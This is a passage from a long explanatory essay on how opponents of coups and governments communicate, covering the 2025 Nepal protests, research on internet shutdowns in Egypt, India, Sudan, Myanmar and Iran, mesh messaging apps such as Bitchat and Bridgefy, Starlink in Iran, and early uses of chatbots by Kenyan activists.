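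On 8 September large crowds, including students in school uniform, marched on the parliament in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and at least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but by then protesters were also angry about the deaths. The next day crowds defied a curfew and set fire to the parliament, the main government complex and politicians' homes. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned that afternoon, about a day after the first march, and the army took over security in the evening.

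The protesters had now removed a government without agreeing on a replacement, the problem Tufekci describes. They took the question to Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, where organizers ran a server with more than 100,000 members. After hours of debate, Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for opposing corruption, won about half of some 7,700 votes. Protest representatives met the army chief and the president, and on 12 September Karki became interim prime minister. The president dissolved the lower house of parliament and called an election for March 2026. The unrest had killed 76 people and injured more than 2,600.

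The election took place on schedule. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, a young party that had won 20 seats in 2022, won 182 of 275. Its candidate for prime minister was Balendra Shah, a rapper and former mayor of Kathmandu who had allied with it in December. Oli lost his seat. Karki handed over to Shah on 27 March 2026, a little over six months after she took office.

The protesters quickly won nearly everything they first asked for. Users of a chat server also chose a name that others could negotiate over, which Tufekci says quick movements struggle to do. But the 7,700 people who took part were a tiny, self-selected fraction of a country of about 30 million, and anyone with an account could join, even from abroad. Their choice mattered because the president and the army chief were willing to accept it. A political party that already had members and candidates then used the public mood to win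 seats.

Nepal also differs from resistance to a coup because the protesters forced out a prime minister, Oli, who had come to power lawfully. The constitution normally requires a prime minister to be a member of parliament, which Karki was not, and lawyers disputed both her appointment and the dissolution. Protesters can bring down a government quickly, as they did in Nepal, but there they had to improvise what came next.

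### Why resistance to a coup needs less

Opponents of a coup usually have less to work out on the spot than a movement against an established government, which must agree on who should rule and which laws should change. Those questions split quickly assembled crowds. People resisting a coup can demand that the lawful government return or, as in Seoul, that soldiers leave and parliament vote. Supporters of rival parties can agree on such demands without settling their other disagreements.

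Fast protests may also win before a tactical freeze could hurt them. The freeze Tufekci describes appears when a government survives the first crowds and starts to wait or bargain, which can take weeks. The contest in Seoul was over in one night. Chenoweth's success rates are a poor guide to such a night, because they mostly describe campaigns against governments that already controlled their armies. A crowd can sway undecided officers in the first hours of a coup, but not a month later.

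But organization matters even when resistance forms within hours. The unions that declared a strike in Burkina Faso in 2015 had existed for decades, and the South Korean lawmakers who climbed the fence belonged to parties that could call them together. Quick communication helped these organizations act, and it would have achieved less without them. Tufekci's criticism applies in full if consolidators survive the first few days, as they did in Myanmar, because their opponents then also need ways to support strikers, replace arrested leaders and decide whether to negotiate.

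It may apply sooner in a self-coup, because a sitting leader can offer a new vote and call that the return to lawful order. Alberto Fujimori did this after he closed Peru's Congress in April 1992. Under pressure from abroad, he agreed to hold elections for a new assembly that would also write a constitution. Some opposition parties ran, others boycotted, and his allies won a majority.

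## Do internet shutdowns stop protests or backfire?

Opponents who organize by phone depend on networks that other people control. In an internet shutdown, the authorities order internet or mobile service cut or severely slowed, locally or nationally. People seizing power have an obvious reason to order one in the first hours. But those who lose their connection may stay at home or go outside to find out what is going on, and researchers have found signs of both.

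### How authorities cut a network

Authorities rarely have to touch any equipment to shut down the internet. Phone and internet companies need a licence to operate, so an order from a regulator, a ministry or the police is usually enough. In December 2018, at the start of protests against Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, the authorities told internet providers to block social media, and each provider did so in its own network. Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, report that such orders in Africa come from the top of the executive, and that shutdowns appear more likely in countries with few providers or a single state-owned one. A sitting leader who attempts a self-coup can send the order through the usual channels, but soldiers who have just arrested the government may have to send men to the companies' offices. The more companies there are, the more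 people might stall.

The forms of shutdown differ mainly in what they leave working.

| Form | What stops | What still works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cut | Nearly all internet traffic, sometimes phone calls too | Whatever the authorities exempt | Iran, January 2026 |
| Mobile data only | Internet on phones | Fixed lines, which many businesses use | Myanmar, March 2021 |
| Throttling | Video, live streams and most apps | Some text, slowly | Togo, July to September 2025 |
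| Platform blocks | Named apps and sites | The rest of the internet | Nepal, September 2025 |
| Approved-site lists | Everything not on the list | Listed services, such as banks | Myanmar, spring 2021 |
| Cutting single SIM cards | The phone lines of chosen people | Everyone else's phones | Xinjiang, western China, 2015 |

According to Rydzak and his coauthors, cutting only mobile internet lets a government put pressure on protesters and keep the economy running, because the people most likely to protest mostly use phones, while businesses rely on fixed lines. Ethiopia moved from complete national cuts to mobile-only ones. Governments can also limit cuts to certain hours. In 2016, the internet in Gabon went off every evening and came back every morning for about a month.

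The fullest count comes from the digital rights organization Access Now. Its report for 2025, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* by Rosson and Anthonio, lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, up from 304 the year before. Of the 313, 125 happened during armed conflict and 64, in 19 countries, during protests or political instability. About half of all the shutdowns affected Myanmar or India. The total includes 94 blocks of particular platforms, and a block on one app counts the same as a national blackout, so the total shows how often authorities use shutdowns but is a poor measure of how many people lost access.

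### Why a cut might shrink or spread a protest

A shutdown makes it harder for protesters to agree on a time and place. It also weakens common knowledge, because people who can't see crowds elsewhere have less reason to think that others are protesting, or that others know about the protests.

The case that shutdowns backfire is also based on the idea that people's decisions to protest depend on what others do. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour built a model of protest on thresholds like Granovetter's, in which each person watches only his own contacts. According to a summary by the technology writer Slee (2011), inactive contacts hold a person back, so cutting some of those links can free him to act.

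Suppose a woman will protest once 30 percent of the people she is in touch with have joined. Online she follows 100 people, 20 of whom are protesting, so she stays at home. After an internet shutdown she can see only the ten households on her street. Four of them, or 40 percent, have gone out to protest, so she joins them. A man with a threshold of 15 percent lives on a quiet street. He would have joined if he had stayed online, but now he sees nobody protesting and stays at home. The shutdown's effect on total turnout therefore depends on how discontented people are spread across the city.

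Hassanpour also expected a cut to anger people who had taken no interest in politics, and to push everyone into more face-to-face contact.

### Cairo, 28 January 2011

Hassanpour's main case is Egypt, where the government shut down the internet and mobile phone networks in the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protest. Until then, the protests in Cairo had centred on Tahrir Square. That day protesters gathered in eight separate places across the city, and a Human Rights Watch observer spoke of "too many protests in too many places" for the police. By 6 p.m. the police had lost control and the government called in the army, which stayed largely neutral. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

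In *Leading from the Periphery and Network Collective Action*, Hassanpour compares the events of 28 January minute by minute with those of 25 January, when the networks still worked. He concludes that cutting the networks scattered the protest and made it grow. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) gives the core argument.

Two days in one city are weak evidence for that. The 28th was a Friday, and activists had already called for marches from mosques after the noon prayers before the networks went down. The crowds might have been just as large and scattered if the networks had stayed up. Slee found the explanation possible but was not convinced.

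Even if Hassanpour is right, scattering protesters across a city helps only some kinds of resistance. It helped in Cairo because there were too few police to be everywhere. In Seoul in 2024, the opponents of martial law had to get lawmakers into one building, so crowds spread across the city would have been much less useful.

### India and Africa

India has provided most of the statistical evidence, because its state governments had ordered about half of the world's known shutdowns by 2019. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) compared collective action in India with and without shutdowns, and found that shutdowns were associated with much larger increases in violent action than in peaceful action. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful march needs an agreed route, a time and some discipline, while a riot needs very little communication, so people who lose phone service switch from marching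 to rioting. But this is only a correlation, and it may also reflect that officials are more likely to cut the network where they expect a riot.

Belenkov and Sedashov (2025), in *A cork or a faucet*, examined whether internet shutdowns in Indian districts from 2016 to 2022 were followed by more or fewer protest events in the same district the next day. In the models with statistically significant results, shutdowns were followed by more protest events. Because of the one-day gap, the later protests cannot have directly caused the shutdown, but officials may have ordered it because they expected protests.

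Belenkov and Sedashov also had no attendance figures. They warn that a shutdown may lead to more protests but smaller ones, with fewer people overall. A march of 50,000 counts as one event, while ten gatherings of 500 count as ten, although they involve a tenth as many people. An officer trying to guess which side will win would probably find the march more impressive.

Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo used ACLED, a database of protests and political violence, to study African countries that disrupted the internet or social media between January 2017 and early May 2019. They found no strong effect in either direction. Where people had already been protesting steadily, protests usually surged or continued at a similar level after a shutdown. In Ethiopia, for instance, the two days with the most simultaneous demonstrations in late 2017 were one before the social media block and one in the middle of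 it.

Rydzak and his coauthors study Sudan in the most detail. The government disrupted social media for 68 days, from December 2018 to February 2019, yet three of the four largest surges of protest came during the block. Only 18 of the uprising's 113 days passed without a mass protest. Violence by protesters almost disappeared, the reverse of the pattern in India. They give much of the credit to the Sudanese Professionals Association, a group of 17 unions that could organize and discipline the protests without Facebook. Many Sudanese also got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide what a user is connecting to.

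The researchers say they were looking for factors worth studying and did not run a statistical test. They picked countries where people were already protesting, which leaves out any place where a shutdown kept a protest from starting.

### Do people blame the government?

If shutdowns backfire because they make people angry, support for the government should fall after one. The political scientist Rebecca Strauch tested this with Afrobarometer surveys that happened to be under way when some outages occurred, comparing people interviewed before an outage with people interviewed after it. She expected the outages to lower people's opinion of their leaders, but found that citizens did not hold the government responsible.

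One plausible reason is that many people don't know the outage was deliberate. Access Now found that governments publicly acknowledged only 33 percent of the shutdowns during protests in 2025. Nepal's government, however, announced its platform ban, and young people knew whom to blame.

Strauch had 953 respondents from affected regions in the first ten days after an outage, but only 187 after three weeks, so slow-building resentment would be hard to detect. People in a repressive country may also hide their anger from an interviewer, as Kuran would expect. Still, her result counts against the idea that a shutdown reliably turns bystanders into opponents.

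### Myanmar, six weeks after the coup

The best evidence from a seizure of power comes from Myanmar. On 15 March 2021, six weeks after the coup, the army ordered operators to block mobile data across the country. The order affected some places more than others, and the economist Alexander Fertig used this difference in *Technology of liberation or control*. He mapped mobile signal strength to estimate how many people in each township had reliable internet before the cut. He then used ACLED's records and more than 17 million Facebook posts to compare how protests changed in well-connected and poorly connected townships.

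Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half, and protest events by about 25 percent. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, the cut reduced the number of protests by a further 8 to 9 percent in the following weeks. It had no such effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. International Crisis Group (2021), an organization that studies conflicts, also judged that the shutdown had made it harder for the opposition to organize street protests.

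Fertig's comparison avoids much of the problem in the Indian studies, because the army cut every township at once rather than picking out the most restless ones. But at about the same time, on 14 March, soldiers and police killed dozens of people in Hlaingthaya, an industrial township of Yangon, and the army then placed several Yangon townships under martial law. These townships are crowded and have good phone coverage, so part of the fall in protest may reflect fear of soldiers rather than the cut. The cut may also have kept some protests out of the records, but if that were the main explanation, recorded violence should probably have fallen too.

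Later shutdowns in Myanmar reduced Facebook activity but had no significant effect on protest. By then the army was arresting people for their posts, its supporters were flooding Facebook with threats, and a smaller share of posts concerned politics. Opponents had largely stopped organizing there, so they lost little when it was blocked. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Technology of Liberation or Control*, a summary of the same research, adds that in the long run better internet access was associated with more political violence and more military control. Those consolidating power may gain more by leaving a network on once they have learned to monitor it.

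### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when protests and violence are considered separately. Fertig found fewer protests and no change in violence, whereas Rydzak found mainly an increase in violence in India. Both results fit the idea that peaceful mass protest needs communication more than rioting does. The additional protests that Belenkov and Sedashov found may have been small.

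A shutdown also takes more away from protesters in some countries than in others. In Sudan, about 28 percent of people were online in late 2018 and some 6 percent used Facebook, while unions and neighbourhoods did much of the organizing. In Myanmar, Facebook dominated social media and became the hub of the resistance within weeks of the coup.

The hardest problem in measuring the effect of shutdowns is that governments order them when unrest is already growing. If protests in a district double each day, from 10 on Monday to 40 on Wednesday, they would reach 80 on Thursday without a shutdown. If officials cut the internet on Wednesday night and Thursday brings 60 protests, the shutdown has prevented 20, but a researcher who compares Thursday with Wednesday will conclude that it caused 20 more. This bias makes shutdowns look as if they backfire, and it probably affects the Indian and African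 results more than the one from Myanmar.

On balance, cutting the internet in the first weeks after a coup probably reduces peaceful protest in a country where people organize online, but does little to prevent violence. None of these researchers measured the first hours, when the outcome is often still undecided. A sudden national blackout might even help opponents then, because everyone would learn at the same moment that something is wrong and could guess that the rest of the country had noticed too. But they wouldn't learn where to go. South Koreans already knew that the Assembly had to vote, so a blackout would have hurt them less than it would hurt people who still had to agree on a plan.

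### Iran, January 2026

Iran shows how long a prepared government can keep the internet off. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) lists three earlier national disruptions: about six days in November 2019, about two weeks in September 2022, and about two weeks during the war with Israel in June 2025. Protests began at the end of December 2025 and spread across the country, and the government cut the internet from 8 to 25 January. On 1 March, during a war with the United States and Israel, it began a second cut that lasted 86 days.

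In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) worked out how the government shut down the internet. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach, and use these announcements to decide where to send traffic. In 2019 Iranian networks withdrew some of their announcements, which outsiders could see. In 2022 and 2026 they left 80 to 88 percent of their announcements in place, and equipment inside Iran's network discarded the traffic. Anyone watching only the announcements would have thought most of Iran was still connected.

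The data on the recovery were misleading too. After each cut ended, internet scans counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before it began. Most of these machines did not exist, and the scans counted them because equipment at Iran's international gateway was sending false replies.

Rosson and Anthonio say that the shutdown helped to hide killings. By 12 February, a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths in the unrest and was examining more than 11,730 further cases. Its count covers the whole period of unrest, so some of these people may have died while the internet was on. The government published its own list of the dead, but rights groups said the real toll was far higher. Access Now recorded 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with grave abuses. A shutdown keeps footage from getting out while it could still bring people into the streets, even if the footage surfaces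 later and people argue about whether it is real.

The protests did not bring down the government. Because the shooting and the blackout happened together, nobody can say how much each contributed to that outcome, and people who have seen their neighbours shot may stay at home even with internet access. Iran's government was also long established and had spent years building its controls. Consolidators who had just taken power would have only the controls the previous government left them, while the leader of a self-coup would have everything the state had built.

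### Cassettes and mosques

*Digital protest can spread quickly, yet still be easy to stop* (Askari, 2026) compares digital protest in Iran with the country's 1979 revolution, which happened without the internet. Opponents of the Shah copied Ayatollah Khomeini's speeches onto audio cassettes and passed them from hand to hand. People met in mosques, and merchants carried news through the bazaars. The Shah's security services could arrest a cleric, close a mosque or confiscate a box of tapes, but they had no central switch to stop the rest. News of a demonstration in one city slowly reached the others, and people came to believe that the opposition was national and growing.

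In 2026 a video could cross Iran in minutes, but only through a few points that the government controlled. Askari writes that during the shutdown, a person in Shiraz might still know that his neighbours were protesting but could hardly find out whether people in Tehran or Mashhad were. The government didn't have to persuade anyone that it was popular as long as its opponents couldn't tell how many they were.

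This is a good account of how a shutdown undermines common knowledge, but the comparison can't show that cassettes would have done better in 2026, because the Shah's army eventually declared itself neutral, while the security forces in January 2026 kept shooting. Cassettes and mosques also existed in countries where uprisings failed.

The old channels were also very slow. In early 1978, protests in Iran often followed the mourning ceremonies held forty days after a death, so deaths in one city led to marches in another about six weeks later. A round in Granovetter's model could therefore take forty days, while people seizing power need only hours or days to secure a capital. Resistance to a coup may still be able to use existing networks that don't run through a telecom operator, such as the mosque loudspeakers in Istanbul in 2016. Satellite links and phones that connect directly to each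 other could serve a similar purpose.

### What a shutdown costs the people who order it

A national shutdown also hits banks, shops, hospitals and the government's own offices. In Myanmar, Crisis Group described the social and economic damage as huge. The Independent reported that Telenor, the Norwegian owner of a large mobile operator, was writing off the value of its business there, about $780 million. The write-off reflected the whole situation after the coup, including the shutdown.

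People trying to consolidate power have particular reason to fear the damage from a shutdown, because they need to look certain to win. An announcement that the country is calm is less convincing when payments fail and people can't reach their relatives. A shutdown also gives civil servants who would rather not cooperate an honest excuse for doing nothing.

But these costs build up over days and weeks, whereas the benefit to consolidators may come on the first night. A twelve-hour blackout would do little economic damage compared with what they would lose if they failed. The expense is therefore a better argument against long shutdowns than against short ones, and Fertig's results suggest that later shutdowns also do less to reduce protest.

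Governments can limit the disruption further by targeting their cuts. Myanmar's army moved to allowing only approved sites and services. Telenor objected that this would not bring the benefits of an open internet. In Delhi in 2026, the authorities suspended mobile internet and used signal jammers around protest sites, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance*. People a few streets away could carry on almost as usual.

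A local cut is cheap enough for a government to order early and keep going. It also gives bystanders less reason to be angry and doesn't alert the whole country. However, people just outside the affected area can still pass on the news. If soldiers had jammed phones around the Assembly in Seoul, they might have stopped Lee's live stream from the fence, but Yoon's announcement was already on national television.

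Cutting off individual SIM cards could do more damage for the number of people disconnected, because it could isolate the few people others would follow, as the wall does in Granovetter's square. Consolidators could easily list party leaders and well-known activists, but the list would not have included the musician in Seoul who rarely went to rallies.

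## Can protesters keep in touch when the network is cut?

When mobile service is cut, phones can still exchange messages with nearby phones over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. People with a satellite dish can reach the internet without using a domestic network. Protesters have tried both, with mixed results.

### What encryption hides

End-to-end encryption keeps the company that carries a message from reading it. Each phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives out. Two phones can then compute the same secret number, each by combining its own private key with the other's public key. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public keys cannot compute it. The phones use this number to scramble their messages. WhatsApp and Signal work this way, so soldiers who took over an operator's data centre would find only scrambled text.

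The authorities might still learn who wrote to whom and when. They could also take a phone from someone they arrest and read what is on it. Good apps limit this damage by constantly replacing their keys and deleting the old ones, so that captured keys don't unlock messages the authorities recorded earlier, a property called forward secrecy. The start of a conversation is another weak point, because an attacker who substitutes his own public key for a friend's can read every message and pass it on without either person noticing. To rule this out, the two people have to compare a code, ideally in person, which few do.

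### From phone to phone

Encryption doesn't help if messages can't be sent. When the network is cut, mesh messaging apps can still pass them directly from phone to phone, usually over Bluetooth. The best-known current example is Bitchat, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released in July 2025.

Suppose Asha is in a square without mobile service and wants to write to Ravi, who is 100 metres away. Her phone repeatedly sends out a short Bluetooth signal and connects to phones in range that also have the Bitchat app. CryptoSlate's *Jack Dorsey launches Bitchat, a Bluetooth-based messaging platform*, which draws on the app's white paper, puts that range at 30 metres. Ravi is out of range, so Asha's phone sends the scrambled message to nearby phones, which pass it on until it reaches his. Only his phone can unscramble it. Each message has a counter that drops at every hop, and phones stop passing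 the message on when the counter runs out, so that copies don't circulate forever and clog the network. The Bitchat project's documentation gives a limit of seven hops.

If Ravi's phone is off, the app stores the message and delivers it once a connection appears. Stored messages lack forward secrecy, so someone who recorded one and later seized Ravi's phone might be able to read it.

An officer nearby with a radio receiver can't read Ravi's private messages, but anyone on the same network can read the public chat rooms, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The app requires no account or phone number, but each device uses a permanent identifier that nearby radios can pick up. If the same identifier turns up at marches on Monday and Thursday and outside a student hostel on Friday night, the officer has a short list of suspects. The original design included dummy messages and random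 delays, according to heise online's *Bitchat is Jack Dorsey's internet-free messaging app*, but these hide who wrote a message, not whose phone is present. FireChat, an earlier app, also attached a permanent user ID to every message, according to research summarized by Lantern, which makes tools for getting around censorship.

### How far a message gets

The Tribune's *Bitchat & the challenge of Internet-free messaging* gives Bluetooth a range of 30 to 100 metres, depending on the phone, so a message limited to seven hops can travel 210 to 700 metres at best. In July 2026 the Indian government cut mobile internet within 1.5 km of a protest site in Delhi. A message sent from the centre would have needed 50 hops of 30 metres to reach the edge, and even with 100-metre hops it would have got less than halfway. Real ranges are probably shorter, because bodies weaken Bluetooth signals and people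 don't stand in straight lines. Developers could raise the hop limit, but then more phones would repeat each message and crowd the same radio channels.

The number of phones nearby matters as much as the limit. A circle with a radius of 30 metres covers about 2,800 square metres, so in a full square with one person per square metre, 2,800 people are within range. If one in a hundred has the app, a message can pass to any of 28 phones. On a quiet street with one person per 100 square metres, only 28 people are within range, and most of the time none of them has the app. Mesh messaging therefore works better among people who have already gathered than for bringing them together. It could have helped the crowd outside the Assembly in Seoul, but not the lawmakers who were still at home.

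People who move around can carry messages much further than a radio can send them. The documentation of Noise, an Android app for sharing posts without a network, describes a method called epidemic routing, in which two phones that come near each other exchange their stored messages. Someone walking at 5 km an hour could carry messages from the centre of the Delhi zone to its edge in 18 minutes, and someone on a bus could carry them to another city by evening. How well this works depends on how many people make such trips and how many messages an app lets strangers' phones store.

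### Hong Kong, 2019

In June 2019, huge marches began in Hong Kong against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and they grew into a democracy movement that lasted into the following year. Protesters prepared for the network to be cut. The authorities closed metro stations and banned masks, but they never shut down the internet across the city, so most organizing took place on ordinary online services.

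Telegram, a messaging app, was the main tool. Protesters used large public channels to report where the police were and where first-aiders needed supplies, and small private groups to plan their own actions. They sometimes used polls in the app to decide whether to stay or leave. Telegram does not encrypt group chats end to end, so their secrecy depended on the company and on members using false names. In August 2019 local engineers showed that anyone could match phone numbers to accounts in public groups by adding long lists of numbers as contacts, and Telegram then changed its settings. The police had already arrested the administrator of one large group in June.

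Protesters debated strategy on LIHKG, a local forum where users vote posts up or down. Because the votes were public, the forum worked partly like a broadcast.

Protesters used AirDrop, an iPhone feature for sharing files with nearby phones, to send leaflets to strangers on trains and to visitors from the mainland, where censors blocked news of the protests. In 2022 Apple limited the feature on phones in China so that users could receive files from strangers for only ten minutes at a time.

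Tens of thousands of people installed Bridgefy, a Bluetooth mesh app, in early September, mostly as a precaution. *CJP Protests* (Ullekh, 2026) quotes the BBC's explanation that protesters were turning to it in case the authorities cut off the internet.

The government announced the withdrawal of the bill that month, and in November pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. Then the pandemic emptied the streets, and on 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law under which the authorities arrested many of the movement's best-known figures. By then the police had arrested thousands of protesters. The protesters communicated very well for a year, but they couldn't split the police or make Beijing accept the movement's other demands.

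### What researchers learned from Bridgefy

In *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (2021), the cryptographer Martin Albrecht and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that an attacker could track Bridgefy users, map who was writing to whom and impersonate anyone. An attacker could also decrypt private messages by sending altered copies to a phone and watching how it responded. The worst flaw for protesters during a shutdown was that an attacker could bring down the whole network with a single message that expanded enormously when a phone unpacked it.

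Bridgefy's developers adopted the encryption protocol that Signal uses. In *Breaking Bridgefy, again* (2022), Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson showed that an attacker could still read private messages, because the app's own code let the attacker switch the recipient's identity between checking a message and encrypting it. They also found that most of the earlier flaws remained.

Neither study shows that the Hong Kong police used these flaws. They had little reason to, since protesters still had the internet.

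*Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021), also by the Royal Holloway group, reports interviews with 11 people who had taken part in the protests. The participants preferred Telegram and trusted its security. They worried most about arrests, because one captured phone could expose a whole group. When they suspected that the police had someone, they removed that person from the group and deleted messages. This manually provided some of the protection that forward secrecy gives automatically. The administrators who did this had become leaders, although the movement claimed to have none. Eleven people can't represent hundreds of thousands, but their answers suggest that frontline groups need quick ways to expel a member at least as much as they need stronger encryption.

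### Delhi, July 2026

Mesh messaging faced a harder test in Delhi than in Hong Kong. The Cockroach Janta Party began online in May 2026 as satire, after India's chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches. Its first campaign arose from alleged irregularities and a leaked paper in the medical college entrance exam, according to Association for Progressive Communications' *From the internet to the streets* (2026). Protesters camped at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, and demanded the education minister's resignation. On 20 July police used tear gas and batons against tens of thousands of demonstrators, who reported that their mobile internet slowed or stopped. Three days later the home ministry suspended mobile internet around the site for eight hours, according to The Straits Times' *India's Gen Z protesters adapt to internet curbs*.

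By then many protesters had prepared. Downloads of Bitchat rose 32-fold on 19 July, four days before the order, according to figures cited in The Siasat Daily's *India gave GitHub 3 hours to delete Bitchat*. Business Standard's *What is Bitchat, Jack Dorsey's messaging app removed from app stores?* (2026) reports that India accounted for about 85 percent of the app's worldwide downloads between 17 and 23 July, up from about 1 percent in the previous 30 days. Downloads don't show how many people used the app or where they were. Protesters told The Tribune that Bitchat helped them find friends, share information about medical and legal help, pass on plans and avoid the police.

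Kumar Shalabh, a 21-year-old protester, used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to look for new ways to communicate. It is unclear whether either led him to the mesh messaging app Bitchat, which a prominent digital rights lawyer was already recommending. A chatbot can answer such a question in seconds and in many languages, which could help someone who has never heard of mesh messaging. But people have to install the app before the network goes down or get a copy from someone nearby.

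Khushi, 19, prepared more simply by agreeing on a meeting place with her friends before they left home. Many others struggled to reach each other or their worried families. One young man said he was receiving calls but the callers couldn't hear him. The app could not hide who had come to the site either, because police used facial recognition on the crowd.

Late on 23 July a cybercrime unit of India's home ministry gave GitHub, the website that hosts Bitchat's code, three hours to remove it. The Tech Trace's *The Indian govt's crackdown on Bluetooth-enabled messaging apps that wasn't?* reports that Google and Apple received similar notices, which also covered Bridgefy and, in Google's case, a third app called Briar. The unit objected that the apps have no accounts or central server, so police can't easily intercept messages or identify users, and people can get around a shutdown. Two executives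 who asked not to be named said officials told the companies the next day that they could ignore the demands. The companies had not removed anything, and GitHub said it first gives developers a chance to appeal.

By the end of the month the education minister had left his post. Too much else was happening to give Bitchat credit for that.

The government acted again in October after protests demanding the chief election commissioner's resignation, according to Hindustan Times' *Bitchat access removed in India after Centre's demand* (2026). This time it used a law that explicitly lets it block online content. Apple and Google removed Bitchat from their Indian app stores, and several internet providers blocked its website. Apple had already removed the app in China in February. A society in Kerala challenged the Indian order in court, and ETV Bharat (2026) reported that the judges had asked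 the central government to respond before a hearing on 11 November.

Phones that already had the app kept it after the removal. National Herald's *Govt blocks Bitchat, but determined users can still bypass the ban* explains that Android users can install it from other sources or, since July, copy it from a phone nearby. Most iPhone users have no practical alternative to Apple's store. Google plans to make installing apps from outside its store more cumbersome in India in 2027.

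Soldiers seizing power overnight would struggle to get Apple and Google to remove an app before morning, but a sitting leader planning a self-coup could arrange the removal months in advance. By the time his opponents needed the app, many would have bought new phones without it.

### An app built in a weekend

Dorsey presented Bitchat as a weekend project and reportedly wrote much of it with Goose, an AI coding tool from his company Block. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026) calls the app "vibe-coded", meaning that he described what he wanted to a language model and let it write most of the code.

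Researchers soon found serious flaws. In July 2025 Alex Radocea showed that an attacker could impersonate a user's trusted contacts because the app's identity check didn't work. In a protest, an impostor could use this to send people towards the police. In *Building secure messaging is hard* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits agreed that the problems were real. It also found that the app kept the same encryption keys for a whole session, so a captured key would unlock more messages than in leading apps, which change keys far more often.

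The developers fixed part of this quickly. By 25 July, a new version of the Bitchat white paper described encryption based on an established, published design, but the permanent identifier was still there a year later.

Bridgefy had worse flaws than these, and people wrote it without AI tools, so AI is not the only cause of such flaws. AI made it possible to produce a working app within days, but finding its flaws still required specialists, and people who hear about an app during a crisis have no time to wait for specialists to review it. The Human Rights Foundation, which supports activists living under authoritarian governments, encourages them to build software with AI but warns them not to rely on AI alone to design or audit its security. In January 2026 it brought together eight dissidents and a group of programmers, who produced tools for the dissidents' movements in 28 hours.

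The foundation also describes how Ugandans got Bitchat before the government shut off the internet on the eve of the 15 January 2026 election. The opposition candidate Bobi Wine had urged people to download it, and hundreds of thousands did so before the shutdown. Having a trusted politician who expected the shutdown mattered more there than writing the software quickly.

### Satellite dishes in Iran

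A satellite link avoids both the short range of Bluetooth and the government's control of the gateways. Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, connects a small dish to satellites in low orbit, which pass the traffic to a ground station in another country. Iran has never licensed the service, so smugglers bring in the dishes. Estimates for January 2026 were often around 50,000 terminals, but there is no reliable count. That would be one terminal for every 1,800 of Iran's roughly 90 million people, although neighbours can share one over Wi-Fi.

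The government responded with jamming. A Starlink terminal uses satellite navigation signals such as GPS to find its location, and those signals are so weak on the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. Amir Rashidi, who monitors Iran's internet for the rights organization Miaan Group, said in January that Starlink users were losing about 30 percent of their data, and more than 80 percent in some places. A user losing 30 percent can probably still upload a short video but may not be able to live stream.

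Owning a dish is also dangerous. A law passed in 2025 made buying, selling or using one punishable by up to two years in prison, with much harsher penalties for people convicted of helping hostile states. Security forces searched for dishes and announced arrests. A dish is hard to hide because it needs a clear view of the sky, and the authorities can trace its signal.

The company has to cooperate as well. SpaceX waived its fees in Iran during the January protests, but that same month it disabled its terminals in Uganda before the election, after the regulator objected that it had no licence. Opponents of a seizure of power could lose the service if the new rulers were better able to put pressure on the company.

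### News from the next city

Protesters can't easily use mesh apps or satellite dishes to show everyone in a country that everyone else knows something too. If crowds gather in two squares 1.5 km apart, a walker can carry a message from the first to the second in 18 minutes, but the first crowd learns that it arrived only when a reply comes back, 36 minutes after the message was sent. If the squares are in cities eight hours apart by road, the round trip takes 16 hours. A group seizing power that needs twelve hours to secure the capital would have finished by then, and an officer deciding whether to obey it would have seen only the crowd in front of him.

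A Starlink user can read the news from every city within seconds, but he doesn't know who else has seen it. A few Starlink dishes can still help restore common knowledge if someone connects them to a broadcast. In Iran, people used them to send videos to Persian-language television channels abroad. Millions of Iranians can watch such channels through ordinary satellite dishes, which only receive and so emit no signal the authorities could trace. Yeltsin's supporters got word out through foreign radio in much the same way in 1991. The Iranian government jams the television channels too, and viewers have to trust that the footage is real.

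People can also create common knowledge before a cut, as Khushi and her friends did when they chose their meeting place at home. A union or party could do the same for a whole country by announcing publicly, long before any crisis, that if soldiers ever close parliament, everyone should go to their town hall at noon the next day. But the consolidators would also know the time and place, and could send soldiers there first.

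## What can language models do for an opposition movement?

Once people can reach each other, someone still has to write the appeal, translate it, answer questions and keep track of what is happening across the city. Most of this work is reading and writing, so language models can do much of it. Activists have used them since 2024, but almost nobody has measured how much time they saved or how good the results were. Many uses are still only proposals.

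### Kenya, June 2024

The best-documented case comes from Kenya, where the government introduced a finance bill on 9 May 2024 to raise another 346 billion shillings, about $2.7 billion. On 13 June, five days before the street protests began, a software developer named Kelvin Ndemo released a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT. Techweez (2024) reports that he gave it all 132 pages so that Kenyans could ask it questions about the bill.

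Finance Bill GPT was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone sets up with their own instructions and documents. When a user asked what the bill would do to fuel prices, for example, the chatbot could look up the relevant passages and use them to write an answer in plain words. This replaced some of the work of a journalist or lawyer. *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education* (Musau, 2024) describes other chatbots that soon covered an information technology bill, the new health insurance fund and Kenyan law more generally. One that appeared at the end of June listed the corruption cases linked to any politician a user named, with sources.

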